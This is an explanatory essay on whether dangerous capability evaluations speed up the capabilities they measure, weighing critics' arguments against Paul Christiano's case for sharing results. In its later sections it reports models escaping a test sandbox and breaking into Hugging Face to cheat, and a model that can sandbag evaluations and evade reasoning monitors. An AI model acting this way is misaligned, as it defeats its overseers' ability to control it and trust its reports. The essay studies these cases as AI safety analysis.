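# Do dangerous capability evaluations speed up the capabilities they measure?

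## What these evaluations are and how measuring could speed development

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, whether or not it normally would. Typical examples are breaking into computer networks, helping to make biological weapons, and automating AI research. AI companies and governments run these tests on new models and use the results to decide what precautions a model needs. Some people who work on AI safety worry that the tests also speed up the development of these capabilities, by giving developers a target or by showing competitors what is possible.

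Dangerous capability evaluations test what a model can do, whatever its usual behaviour. A model that refuses every request for help with a cyberattack may still be able to carry one out, and anyone who steals it or finds a way round the refusals gets that ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates these evaluations from alignment evaluations, which cover a model's propensity to do harm. It lists nine capabilities worth testing, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and building new AI systems.

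A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. The evaluation is the whole procedure around it, including the tools the model gets and how testers report the result. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, made this distinction in a 2025 call for proposals. Scores can be simple. For example, the UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, and counted how many steps each model completed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22.

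Much of the difficulty lies in elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or training to bring out the most a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, and OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound. This caution is reasonable because, as Shevlane and colleagues point out, GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it significantly better. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

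Developers do much of the testing themselves, since they have the fullest access to their own models. METR, a nonprofit that began as ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release in 2023. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that outside evaluators tend to get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

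A score means little until someone compares it with what people can already do. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, pictures each would-be attacker on a partly built ladder, where evaluations should measure which missing rungs the model supplies. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Carrying out a protocol is a separate step from writing one, and in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, AI help made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work.

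Whether a model is judged dangerous also depends on the baseline. OpenAI measures a model's help in biology against the tools available in 2021, and its help in AI research against the output of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most frameworks instead compare a new model with existing AI systems, which can make a steadily growing danger look like acceptable progress.

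### From a task to a decision

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires extra precautions. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties precautions to these thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such arrangements "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model reaches the threshold, the developer must do certain things. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes and needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development.

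OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its evaluation of the model covered every step from task to decision. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that involves turning known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model might have seen the test material in training. Its testers therefore built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found working attacks on both.

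A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold, and that it was pausing whatever internal work with it did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later with stronger protections and gave only a limited group access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

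Little of this followed automatically from the 100% score, because an internal committee weighs scores together with other evidence and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Outside results also left room for judgement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reported that success on the firm's Hard challenges rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with Astra, but neither model solved a challenge in the top category, Elite. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

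### What there is to disclose

"Publishing an evaluation" can mean at least six things, and they differ a good deal in what they give away.

| What the evaluator discloses | What an outsider gains |
|---|---|
| That the capability exists | Knowledge that the thing can be done |
| The score | How far a model has got, and how quickly successive models improve |
| The tasks | Material to practise or train on |
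| The elicitation method | A way to get more out of models that already exist |
| Transcripts | A record of what the model tried, step by step |
| Internal evidence | Training measurements and results from unreleased models |

OpenAI disclosed Astra's threshold level and its ExploitBench score but described the newer V8 benchmark as internal. ARC Evals withheld transcripts in 2023. Elicitation methods deserve more attention than they usually get, because a prompt or tool that elicits an ability from one model may well work on a similar one. Publishing such a method therefore gives others part of the capability.

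Developers' reports leave out a lot. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing a model, but reserves the right to redact or summarise. For chemical and biological risks, no single model report met the reporting criteria of STREAM, a proposed standard, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

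Internal evidence is the kind outsiders see least, and safety proposals can make it public. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a November 2026 proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki wants developers to agree on training limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. He also named the range of values in which he expects further transformative capabilities. Other developers can use that range to judge when to be careful, and presumably also as a target. It is only a rough guide, though, because Davidmanheim objects that OpenAI and Anthropic split words into different numbers of units, so their figures are not directly comparable.

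### Four routes from measurement to speed

Evaluations could speed development most directly by becoming optimization targets, which are measures that developers deliberately train or engineer their systems to score well on. A team can easily check a change against a benchmark and keep it if it helped. When tasks are published, other actors can also train their models on them, which is why Shevlane and colleagues call such datasets dual use. Open Philanthropy's 2025 funding call for harder tests of dangerous capabilities also invited work on how to avoid "turning dangerous capabilities into optimization targets". Keeping a test secret gives only partial protection, because a developer can still use its own unpublished test to guide training.

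A result can also serve as a feasibility signal, meaning evidence that something can be done, which may lead others to try it or spend more on it. Shevlane and colleagues compare this to the nuclear bomb, where by one account the most valuable secret in the 1940s was that it could be built. Announcing a result is enough to send this signal, even without releasing the tasks or method. Because some model already has the capability, the signal comes too late to speed up its first arrival, but it can help the next developer reach it sooner or hasten the next advance beyond it.

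A striking demonstration may persuade an investor or a ministry to give a field higher priority, even when nobody doubted that the capability was feasible, and researchers may follow the funding. Shevlane and colleagues worried about investment in weapons programmes, cyber-offence and digital repression, where new spending contributes directly to the harm.

Competitors can also learn from the results that they are falling behind, because scores on dangerous capabilities often track a model's overall ability. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a competitor would then rush its own release or give up some safety work to catch up. A rushed release makes a capability available sooner but doesn't itself make it exist sooner. Money from an early release can pay for the next model, and so could speed up development, but evidence of rushed releases isn't enough to show that this happens.

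### Acceleration is a counterfactual

Acceleration means that a capability arrives earlier than it would have if nobody had run or published the evaluation. If the capability arrives at date *t*₁ and would otherwise have arrived at date *t*₀, the acceleration is *t*₀ − *t*₁. This difference can be negative if an alarming result makes a developer slow down. Observers can see only *t*₁, so they have to estimate *t*₀, and most of the disagreement is about that estimate.

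A score that rises after a benchmark appears does not show that the benchmark sped up development, because models also improve for reasons unrelated to any particular test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the AI Security Institute's view that cyberattack abilities increasingly emerge as a by-product of general gains in autonomy and programming, without developers training for them explicitly. If that is right, scores on hacking tests would have risen even if the tests had never been released. That still leaves open whether the tests contribute. CSIS notes that AI development favors skills whose results are easy to check, such as coding, and hacking tests are convenient to train against for the same reason.

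A test might not change when the first capable model is built, but still help a fifth company or a hostile state get one sooner. If the danger grows with the number of people who have the capability, when these later developers get it could matter more than when the first one does.

### What Goodhart's law does and doesn't predict

A score can also rise without any gain in ability if developers train the model on the test questions, by accident or on purpose. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. OpenAI used a new V8 benchmark of recently disclosed flaws to check for the accidental kind. Astra did well on it too, so memorised answers are a poor explanation for its overall performance.

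Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A test score can be treated as the sum of real ability and gaming, where gaming covers everything else that raises the score, from memorised answers to outright cheating. People trying to raise the score will put their effort into whichever is easier to increase. The law predicts that gaming will grow and the score will come to overstate ability, but it doesn't establish that publishing a test for a dangerous capability increases the capability itself. If all the effort went into gaming, publishing the test would make it useless as a warning without speeding up the capability's development.

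The argument for acceleration therefore needs a further premise, that acquiring the ability is the easiest way to raise the score, or at least that training for the score also develops some of the ability. The better the test, the better this premise holds. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks that challenge world-class experts for days, on which a high score corresponds to high performance in the real world. It also wanted a private test set, whose tasks are kept unpublished so that developers cannot train on them. Each of these requirements makes it harder to raise the score without acquiring the ability. A private test set stops a company from memorising the answers, but the company can still read the description of the ability and train for that.

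Gaming a test can also demonstrate the ability it is meant to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face, where, according to CSIS, they obtained information that helped them cheat. The break-in showed real hacking ability, even though the cheating made any resulting score worthless.

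The makers of an ordinary mathematics benchmark hope that developers who chase the score will make their models better at mathematics, whereas people who test for hazards fear the abilities they measure. Yet many of those abilities are also commercially valuable. OpenAI describes both the benefits and the dangers of each category it tracks: biological knowledge that could lead to cures or weapons, cyber skill that protects systems or attacks them, and AI research that yields helpful capabilities faster and makes AI harder to control.

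A developer therefore has reasons to want both high and low scores. A high score advertises a strong product, but under a safety framework it can also bring delays and restrictions. Open Philanthropy warned that developers have incentives to play down their models' risks, and asked for research on how easily someone could train a model to do worse on a dangerous capability test without testers noticing. Goodhart's law also applies to the pressure to score low, where it predicts scores that understate the danger.

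How much a test speeds up development also depends on the commercial value of the ability it measures. Developers would have pursued programming skill without hazard tests, so a test that mostly measures programming probably adds little speed. Companies have little reason to train for an ability with no market, such as releasing a pathogen, although a weapons programme might be interested. Acceleration is most plausible for abilities that are valuable but that developers could not yet measure well. The clearest candidate is AI research automation, the use of AI systems to do AI research and development. Open Philanthropy put it first among the capabilities it wanted new tests for, and noted that developers already have strong economic incentives to improve it.

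## The view that publishing evaluations feeds the race

The case against publishing dangerous capability evaluations comes mostly from people who are worried about AI, and they make it more in forum posts, interviews and survey answers than in formal papers. Early in 2025, a writer who posts as Quinn argued that evals (evaluations) "pump up races". Quinn wrote that people love to see a number go up, so AI companies treat every new chart on which no model yet scores well as a challenge. Quinn demanded that each evaluation meet a very high standard of being "differentially defensive", meaning that it helps people guard against dangerous AI more than it helps anyone build it, but didn't ask for evaluations to stop and granted that nearly all worthwhile work is a little dual use.

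Charlie Steiner, an AI alignment researcher, raised a similar doubt about benchmarks of machine learning research. Someone building an AI to do such research could use a benchmark to see where the AI falls short. Steiner couldn't see who would use it for safety, and wondered whether it was meant for a legislator, or perhaps a SWAT team deciding when to cut the power to a data centre.

The full argument has five premises:

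1. Developers need good measures of an ability in order to improve it.
2. While a respected test still has room at the top, developers will try to raise their scores on it.
3. Hard, realistic tests are costly, so outsiders who build them do developers' work for them.
4. Striking results persuade people who doubted AI, and some of those people then invest in it.
5. Nobody has a policy response ready that would turn the warning into restraint.

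Investment and training towards tests could each speed up development without the other. The lack of a policy response doesn't affect the speed of development, but it removes the benefit that might otherwise make up for the faster pace.

Suppose that publishing an evaluation brings a capability forward by *a* months, that each month of acceleration adds harm *h*, and that with probability *q* the result leads to precautions worth *v*. Publishing then does net harm, roughly, when *a* × *h* > *q* × *v*. Someone who thinks that nobody will act on the warning puts *q* near zero, so even a few days of acceleration would make publishing harmful on net. People who hold this view also assume, but seldom argue, that *h* is positive, meaning that getting a capability sooner is worse than getting it later.

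### Training towards the test

Even some people who pay for tests think good measures help developers. Ajeya Cotra, whose team at Open Philanthropy funded new tests, wrote in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) that better measurement might let researchers refine architectures and training methods more effectively. She expected the work she was funding to bring superhuman AI sooner, though she thought the benefits were larger.

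An essay from February 2023, *How evals might or might not prevent catastrophic risks*, describes two ways evaluations could speed up capabilities without anyone training a model on the test itself. When a company adopts an evaluation, its researchers want to understand it, so they think in detail about how a model might deceive people or seek power, and they could discover how to make models more capable along the way. Evaluators' own insights into dangerous systems could also leak to the companies.

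A test can guide developers only while scores still have room to rise. Once every good model scores 95%, a real improvement barely changes the score, and people call the benchmark saturated. A saturated test is also useless as a warning, so evaluators build a harder one. Open Philanthropy gave saturation as a reason for its 2025 call for proposals: on LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten humans in two of five categories.

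The public and the developers want the same features in a test. In *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2024) advises on how to make evaluations useful for safety. He prefers evaluations that register improvement over several orders of magnitude to ones with a single pass mark, so that observers can extrapolate. But a team tuning a model would want much the same thing, because a single pass mark doesn't show whether the model is getting closer to it.

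Hard tests have also become expensive. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws on the exploit market. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices. A test with 20 of them would cost $1–2 million before anyone ran a model on it.

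That is a lot for a nonprofit but very little for OpenAI. One leading AI company told Canal that its model could find new flaws by itself. The premise that outsiders save developers work therefore looks weak for the richest companies, at least in hacking, but more plausible for others. Cisco built an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them, and a suitable public test would have spared it that work.

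### Persuading doubters to invest

Some tests are designed to persuade. According to *Open Phil releases RFPs for LLM benchmarks and forecasting*, the funder wanted benchmarks on which high scores would change the minds of sceptical experts and bring researchers with very different starting points much closer to agreement about extreme capabilities and risks.

One reply to Steiner defended benchmarks on similar grounds, arguing that many people in the tech industry still thought AI was a useless fad and needed proof before they would take the danger seriously. The same participant conceded that these doubters were also keeping AI developers from getting the money and respect they wanted. A benchmark that convinces doubters that AI is dangerous also convinces them that it works, and the evaluator cannot control which of these beliefs they act on. Cotra listed the same risk, that measurements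 might demonstrate commercial uses and so attract investment.

This view assumes that published evaluations persuade doubters that AI is capable, which was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's leaders and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly talking about the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Few large investors can still need an evaluation to convince them that AI is capable. A defence ministry that hasn't yet thought about automated hacking is a better example of a doubter.

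### A warning that nobody is ready to use

When a new benchmark came out in early 2025, Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, said she could see no safety benefit in it. People had once believed that results would shock lawmakers into action, but in her view no scientific result will replace advocacy. The public knows too little about advanced AI, and the law has too few precedents, for a finding to have an effect without recommendations, policies and enforcement. One reply was that experts also need evaluations to understand the current state of AI. That is true, but it helps only if the experts can act on what they learn.

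Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superhuman AI, wrote in answer to Cotra's 2023 survey that there was a good chance evaluations would give a false sense of security and miss the real issues. Even with good evaluations, he saw no "workable plan for reacting to the realization that dangerous capabilities are upon us". He predicted that developers would either carry on to disaster, for example by training against their own transparency tools, or realise how much trouble they were in, slow right down and take another route. In either case, he preferred to work immediately on hard limits to capabilities and on alternative approaches to AI.

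Soares's answer only partly supports the case against publishing, and it doesn't mention acceleration. He accepted that some visibility into capabilities is probably necessary. He could imagine evaluations helping to set limits and check that developers kept to them, though he didn't expect this to happen. He answered "No idea" on whether the funding would do more good than harm.

His worry about false security has a technical basis. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. If a company or regulator still treats a clean result as permission to go ahead, the evaluation has removed a reason for caution, and development goes faster even if nobody trained towards the test.

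Three years after Soares's answer, there was still no plan. In September 2026, Axios quoted the judgement that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Solving alignment here means making sure such a system does what people intend.

The most sweeping version of this complaint is *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a 2026 essay by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI. It argues that evaluations make sense only if the law forbids dangerous systems, that no such law exists, and that evaluators are meanwhile spending public and charitable money to test companies' products for free. It also objects that evaluators have reversed the burden of proof, because companies may carry on until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous.

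Critics replied that regulation does exist, citing the EU's AI Act, whose code of practice requires external evaluations for the most serious risks, and laws in California, New York, Texas and South Korea. Some added that lawmakers find it hard to require tests that don't exist yet, so evaluators have to start before the law is written. These are good replies to the claim that there is no law, but they don't address the essay's narrower claim that no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to block, postpone or restrict a model. OpenAI's partial pause over GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 was the company's own decision.

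According to a participant in the Steiner discussion, Connor Leahy, the founder of the AI company Conjecture, went further. He argued in an interview, apparently The Trajectory's *Slamming the Brakes on the AGI Arms Race*, that AI companies use the scientists who make evaluations much as cigarette companies used cancer researchers, to confuse the public about a danger. This charge is about independence and delay, and it could be right even if evaluations didn't speed up anything. The part about independence has some support. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies give access to their private models voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

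The February 2023 essay, which took both dangers seriously, gave a probability of about 2% to evaluations meaningfully accelerating capabilities and about 20% to their failing to produce caution or actively reducing it. Its author called the numbers wild guesses, and each assumed that the previous steps in the story had gone well. Still, their order suggests that the claim that warnings go unused may be better supported than the claim that evaluations accelerate capabilities. By the formula above, though, the claim about warnings can't show net harm unless evaluations also cause some acceleration.

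### What an outside test adds to a developer's own

One objection is that AI companies already have plenty of tests. A commenter called throwaway 2025 told Steiner that a shortage of benchmarks isn't holding developers back, and that adding more is extremely unlikely to speed up their progress much. Another participant thought publishing benchmarks mostly lets the rest of society see progress that the companies were already measuring in private.

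An outside test can still be useful to a developer because it may be harder than the developer's own tests. In 2023, Open Philanthropy found that almost no existing benchmarks were designed to measure progress towards extreme capabilities such as automating research and development. Companies may have had better private benchmarks that it didn't know about, but a test that takes specialists months to design probably contains some ideas that a company's own staff haven't had.

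A published outside evaluation is also more credible than a company's own secret test. Customers and investors will discount a high score that a company gives itself, but they have less reason to discount one from an evaluator who gains nothing from it. When several companies' models attempt the same tasks under the same rules, anyone can rank them. A company can run a rival's released model on its internal test, but the rival has no reason to accept the result. Credibility and comparability make it more rewarding for a developer to improve a model, even though they don't show how to do it. Quinn's remark about charts is about this incentive.

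The objection is therefore stronger against the premise that developers lack measures than against the premise that they compete on public ones. It also creates a difficulty for both sides. An evaluator who tells funders that a new test fills a gap can't easily tell critics that developers already have equivalents, unless the gap is only in public knowledge. Quinn complained that outsiders do work that companies would do anyway. To the extent that this is true, the outsiders waste charitable money, but they speed up development only by the time they save the companies.

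### How much the claim covers

The broadest version of this view covers all capability benchmarks and requires the most evidence. Its proponents must show that a lack of measurement holds back progress in every kind of ability. For abilities with no market, they would have to point to weapons programmes, to investors, or to training for one ability that also improves others. Quinn comes closest to this version, but treats it as a presumption that a good evaluation can overcome.

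Steiner's version covers only software and AI research. He wasn't puzzled by tests for biological weapons, because there the profit motive serves the common interest, since a company improves its product by making it less dangerous. Jonathan Uesato, who also answered Cotra's survey, made a similar distinction. He was more confident about dangerous capability evaluations than about general ones because they are less directly aligned with advancing overall capabilities. Automating AI research is both a hazard and a general capability, so it fits both categories. Steiner's narrower claim doesn't depend on any assumption about abilities without a market, and it concerns the ability whose improvement would speed up all the others. However, the objection about internal tests applies most strongly to this claim, since developers have the strongest reasons to measure programming and research themselves.

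A more modest claim is that evaluations do harm only when evaluators publish them in full, including the tasks, scoring and methods. This claim assumes that developers use the published material and would find it hard to replace. It doesn't depend on the premise about investors, and it fits badly with that premise, because a score alone is enough to impress an investor. Withholding the tasks wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks evaluations speed up capabilities mainly through money or rivalry. The claim also doesn't depend on the premise that warnings go unused, since someone could think the warnings are very valuable and still object to publishing the test.

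### The differentially defensive standard

Under Quinn's standard, an evaluation must help defence more than development, and it must be one that companies would not have produced themselves. On some tests, developers who tried to raise their models' scores would make the models safer. One participant in the discussion, who had built eight language model benchmarks, noted that a model scores better on one of them by learning to deceive, and on another by learning to resist disinformation.

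A dangerous capability evaluation can meet the standard only through what people do with the result, since a higher score always means a more dangerous model. Ngo asks evaluators to work out beforehand what action a result should prompt, and argues that those who don't know would often do better to work on that question than on the test.

Part of the standard may be measurable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper, measured general capability by finding the weighted combination of standard benchmark scores that accounts for most of the variation between models. This measure explained most of the differences between models on many benchmarks described as safety benchmarks. If a test's correlation with general capability is 0.9, general capability accounts for 81% (0.9²) of the variation in its scores, which leaves 19% for everything else.

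If general capability predicts nearly all of a model's hacking score, the hacking test adds little warning beyond what people could have guessed from existing benchmarks. An evaluator who wants to publish another chart then needs some other reason to think it is worth the risk. A high correlation is not a defect in itself, since a hacking test ought to track capability, and it doesn't prove that training for the test would improve models in general.

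## The view that shared measurement is worth the speed it costs

Paul Christiano (2023) argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that sharing information about what AI systems can do makes them significantly less dangerous, even if it also draws more money into AI. His argument challenges the usual assumption in the case against publishing, that getting a capability sooner is worse than getting it later. Christiano had led alignment research at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, which ran ARC Evals at the time. He wrote the piece in July 2023 at the ARC Evals team's request.

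Christiano wanted evaluators to share their tasks, their results, their impressions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and even small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. (An agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as running code or browsing the web.) His claim therefore covers elicitation methods as well as scores. A few days later, ARC Evals published much less than he wanted, and he thought it should eventually be considerably more open.

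### Who learns something new

Christiano first argues that a company that underestimates its model's capabilities will take too few precautions. For example, how much security a company needs depends on how much harm a stolen model could do, which depends on its capabilities. Even a careful company can make mistakes if it assumes that its model can't tell a test from real use.

Governments need the same information. Christiano expected evidence about capabilities to be one of the main influences on policy, unless a dramatic accident came first, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. He thought this evidence would affect policy more than it would affect investment or researchers' interest. Clear evidence also makes reckless policies harder to defend, because their supporters can no longer call the danger speculative.

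He accepted that the same evidence could also speed up development. He thought most of the effect would come through investment, because recent progress had come from larger and more efficient models and hadn't depended much on knowing their weaknesses in detail.

Publication also mostly informs people outside the field, because people who work with language models every day already have a good sense of what the models can do. The most enthusiastic developers were already pushing hard enough to run short of chips, money and trained staff, so each additional enthusiast adds less. Christiano thought policy responds more strongly to clarity and consensus. This argument assumes that developers have adequate measures of their own, which is a factual question.

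Christiano also doubted that evaluators give away important ideas. Within two months of GPT-3's release, several people had independently discovered that it did better when it reasoned in steps, and OpenAI had discussed the idea before training the model. This suggests that an evaluator who published such a trick would bring it forward very little. But Christiano also noted that the idea didn't spread at first, because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method didn't yet work very well. That weakens his example, because a respected evaluation could well spread an idea that exists but hasn't caught on.

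### Trading a day now for part of a day later

Christiano's less intuitive argument is that early work on agents slows later progress. In 2023, companies were spending billions of dollars on larger language models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents mattered a great deal to performance, a backlog of easy improvements would build up. AI researchers call this an overhang, and Christiano compared it to dry tinder. Once agents became profitable, companies would invest heavily and make all the easy improvements at once. People who work on agents earlier make some of those improvements in advance, which leaves fewer for later.

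He thought the same applied to most AI investment in 2023. If AI companies buy all the available chips this year, they can train bigger models next year. To get another boost, they have to wait for the manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and for the boost after that, for new factories.

Suppose that work on agents brings AI forward by one day now and that this gives back *r* days later. Suppose also that a later day is worth *v* times as much for safety as a day now. (In the previous section's formula, *v* stood for the value of precautions.) The net value, measured in present days, is then

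*rv* − 1.

Christiano guessed that *r* is 0.5 and *v* is 2. The half day regained later is then worth one present day, which offsets the day lost, so the net value is zero. He was sympathetic to values of *r* from 0 to 0.9. With *v* still at 2, the net value ranges from −1, where none of the lost day is regained, to +0.8, where speeding up agents makes the world safer. The table adds other values, including a negative *r*, which means that a small acceleration now leads to more acceleration later.

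| Days given back (*r*) | Later day worth the same (*v* = 1) | Worth twice as much (*v* = 2) | Worth four times as much (*v* = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

If each bit of acceleration does harm, as the critics assume, then *rv* is less than 1. Christiano's guesses put *rv* at 1.

His value for *r* is a judgment about where investment is scarce. In a footnote, he pointed out that *r* must average zero across everything that contributes to AI progress, because speeding up all of it by a day only brings the future a day closer. *r* is above zero in neglected areas, which can easily expand later, and below zero in areas that already get a lot of money. He thought *r* was above zero for software and most AI investment, and well below zero for more and better chips.

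Christiano's value for *v* rests on how he expected people to behave as AI gets more powerful. He thought that many more researchers would work on safety, and that they could study real failures in systems similar to the ones they feared. He thought the difference was even larger for policy, where one extra day in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years before, and he expected that value to double several more times. He considered the objection that most useful policy research comes from altruists who would work just as hard in any year, but found it implausible because both the amount and the quality of such research had already gone up.

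One commenter pointed out that the trade also assumes the next big advance won't be catastrophic, because a day given back too late is worthless. If the chance of getting the day back in time is *s*, the net value becomes *srv* − 1. With Christiano's guesses and *s* at 90%, it falls from zero to −0.1. The effect is small unless someone thinks disaster is close.

Christiano thought the world would have been safer if humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more researchers and more but worse computers, because further progress would then have been expensive, slow and easier to regulate. By 2023 he was less sure that acceleration helped, and on balance he expected it to do harm, because society had begun to invest seriously in understanding AI and time had become more valuable.

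### Five to ten times

Christiano's "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities does 5 to 10 times as much good as the acceleration does harm. His estimate of the benefit rests on his belief that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. If it cut the risk by 20%, a ratio of 5 to 10 would mean that acceleration adds back 2–4%. His estimate of the harm rests on the claims about timing and about who learns something new. No measurement supports either estimate. He also described his guess as a "15-30% reduction", apparently meaning the share of the benefit that acceleration cancels, which would imply a ratio of about 3 to 7.

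Even a ratio of 3 leaves a lot of room for error, but the disagreement with critics is larger than that. Nate Soares saw no workable plan for reacting to a warning. If Christiano was implicitly assuming an even chance that better information leads to better precautions, and a critic puts the chance at 5%, the benefit falls by a factor of ten and the costs equal or exceed it. Most of the disagreement is therefore probably about how institutions react, and much less about how quickly developers learn from tests.

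The estimate also depends on timing. Christiano thought information about capabilities would matter most over the following few years, while the main danger was that AI would take people by surprise. He expected the dangers to become clear later anyway. By his reasoning, another published result is worth less in late 2026 than it was in 2023, unless it concerns an ability that people outside the companies haven't noticed yet.

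### Whether agents are a safe way to build AI

Christiano had another reason not to worry about speeding up agents. He thought they were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. He meant programs like AutoGPT, which split a goal into steps and use a language model to propose what a person would consider sensible at each step. People can read the steps and intervene. With good software around it, a weaker model can do the work of a stronger one, and Christiano thought weaker models were less likely to behave well in training while secretly pursuing other aims.

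Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this described a narrow kind of agent that didn't work well. He expected developers to train models end to end, letting them attempt whole tasks in complicated environments and reinforcing whatever succeeds. That process doesn't require a model to plan in steps that people can follow. Christiano guessed that such training would make "at most marginal differences", probably smaller than those from training on human ratings. He also revised his post to clarify that he was defending better software around models, not better end-to-end training.

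Habryka was right about how developers would train agents. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, surveyed 18 people in the industry and found that this kind of training had become central at the leading companies. Developers build a practice environment, such as a copy of Airbnb or a software project containing a bug. The model attempts a task there, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on such environments. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) describes a typical example, in which researchers trained a 357-billion-parameter model on 1,000 simulated workplace tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

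According to Kourabi and Patel (2026), analysts who follow the AI industry, putting more computing power into this training was producing major improvements in capability.

Christiano also thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality of a training environment, even though models had become better behaved over the previous year. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 was a serious case of reward hacking.

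His premise has held up better on the readability of models' reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that the most advanced models still write out their reasoning in text, and calls monitoring this text one of the most valuable ways to oversee them. OpenAI has said its monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face break-in if it had been running.

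But the written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report that their newest models are harder to monitor, although Google DeepMind still describes its model's reasoning as legible and informative. Davies and Bearman note that GPT-6 Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes better than its predecessor and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages in ordinary text.

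Some of this may come from the model's architecture. Habryka had predicted that models would learn to do internally the reasoning they were then writing out. A later commenter called this largely falsified for as long as transformers, the standard design for language models, remained dominant, because they were bad at reasoning through several steps without writing them down. In September 2026, Kahn reported in Fortune that part of Astra uses a variant called a looped transformer. According to Davies and Bearman, this variant lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, but OpenAI hasn't categorically confirmed that Astra uses it.

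OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. That is good news if the flags are accurate, but a model that hides its intentions better could also draw fewer flags. The evidence from 2026 gives little support to the idea that agents are unusually safe. They still reason in text that people can read, but developers train them by rewarding results, and Christiano had valued agents partly because they avoided that kind of training.

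### What remains without that premise

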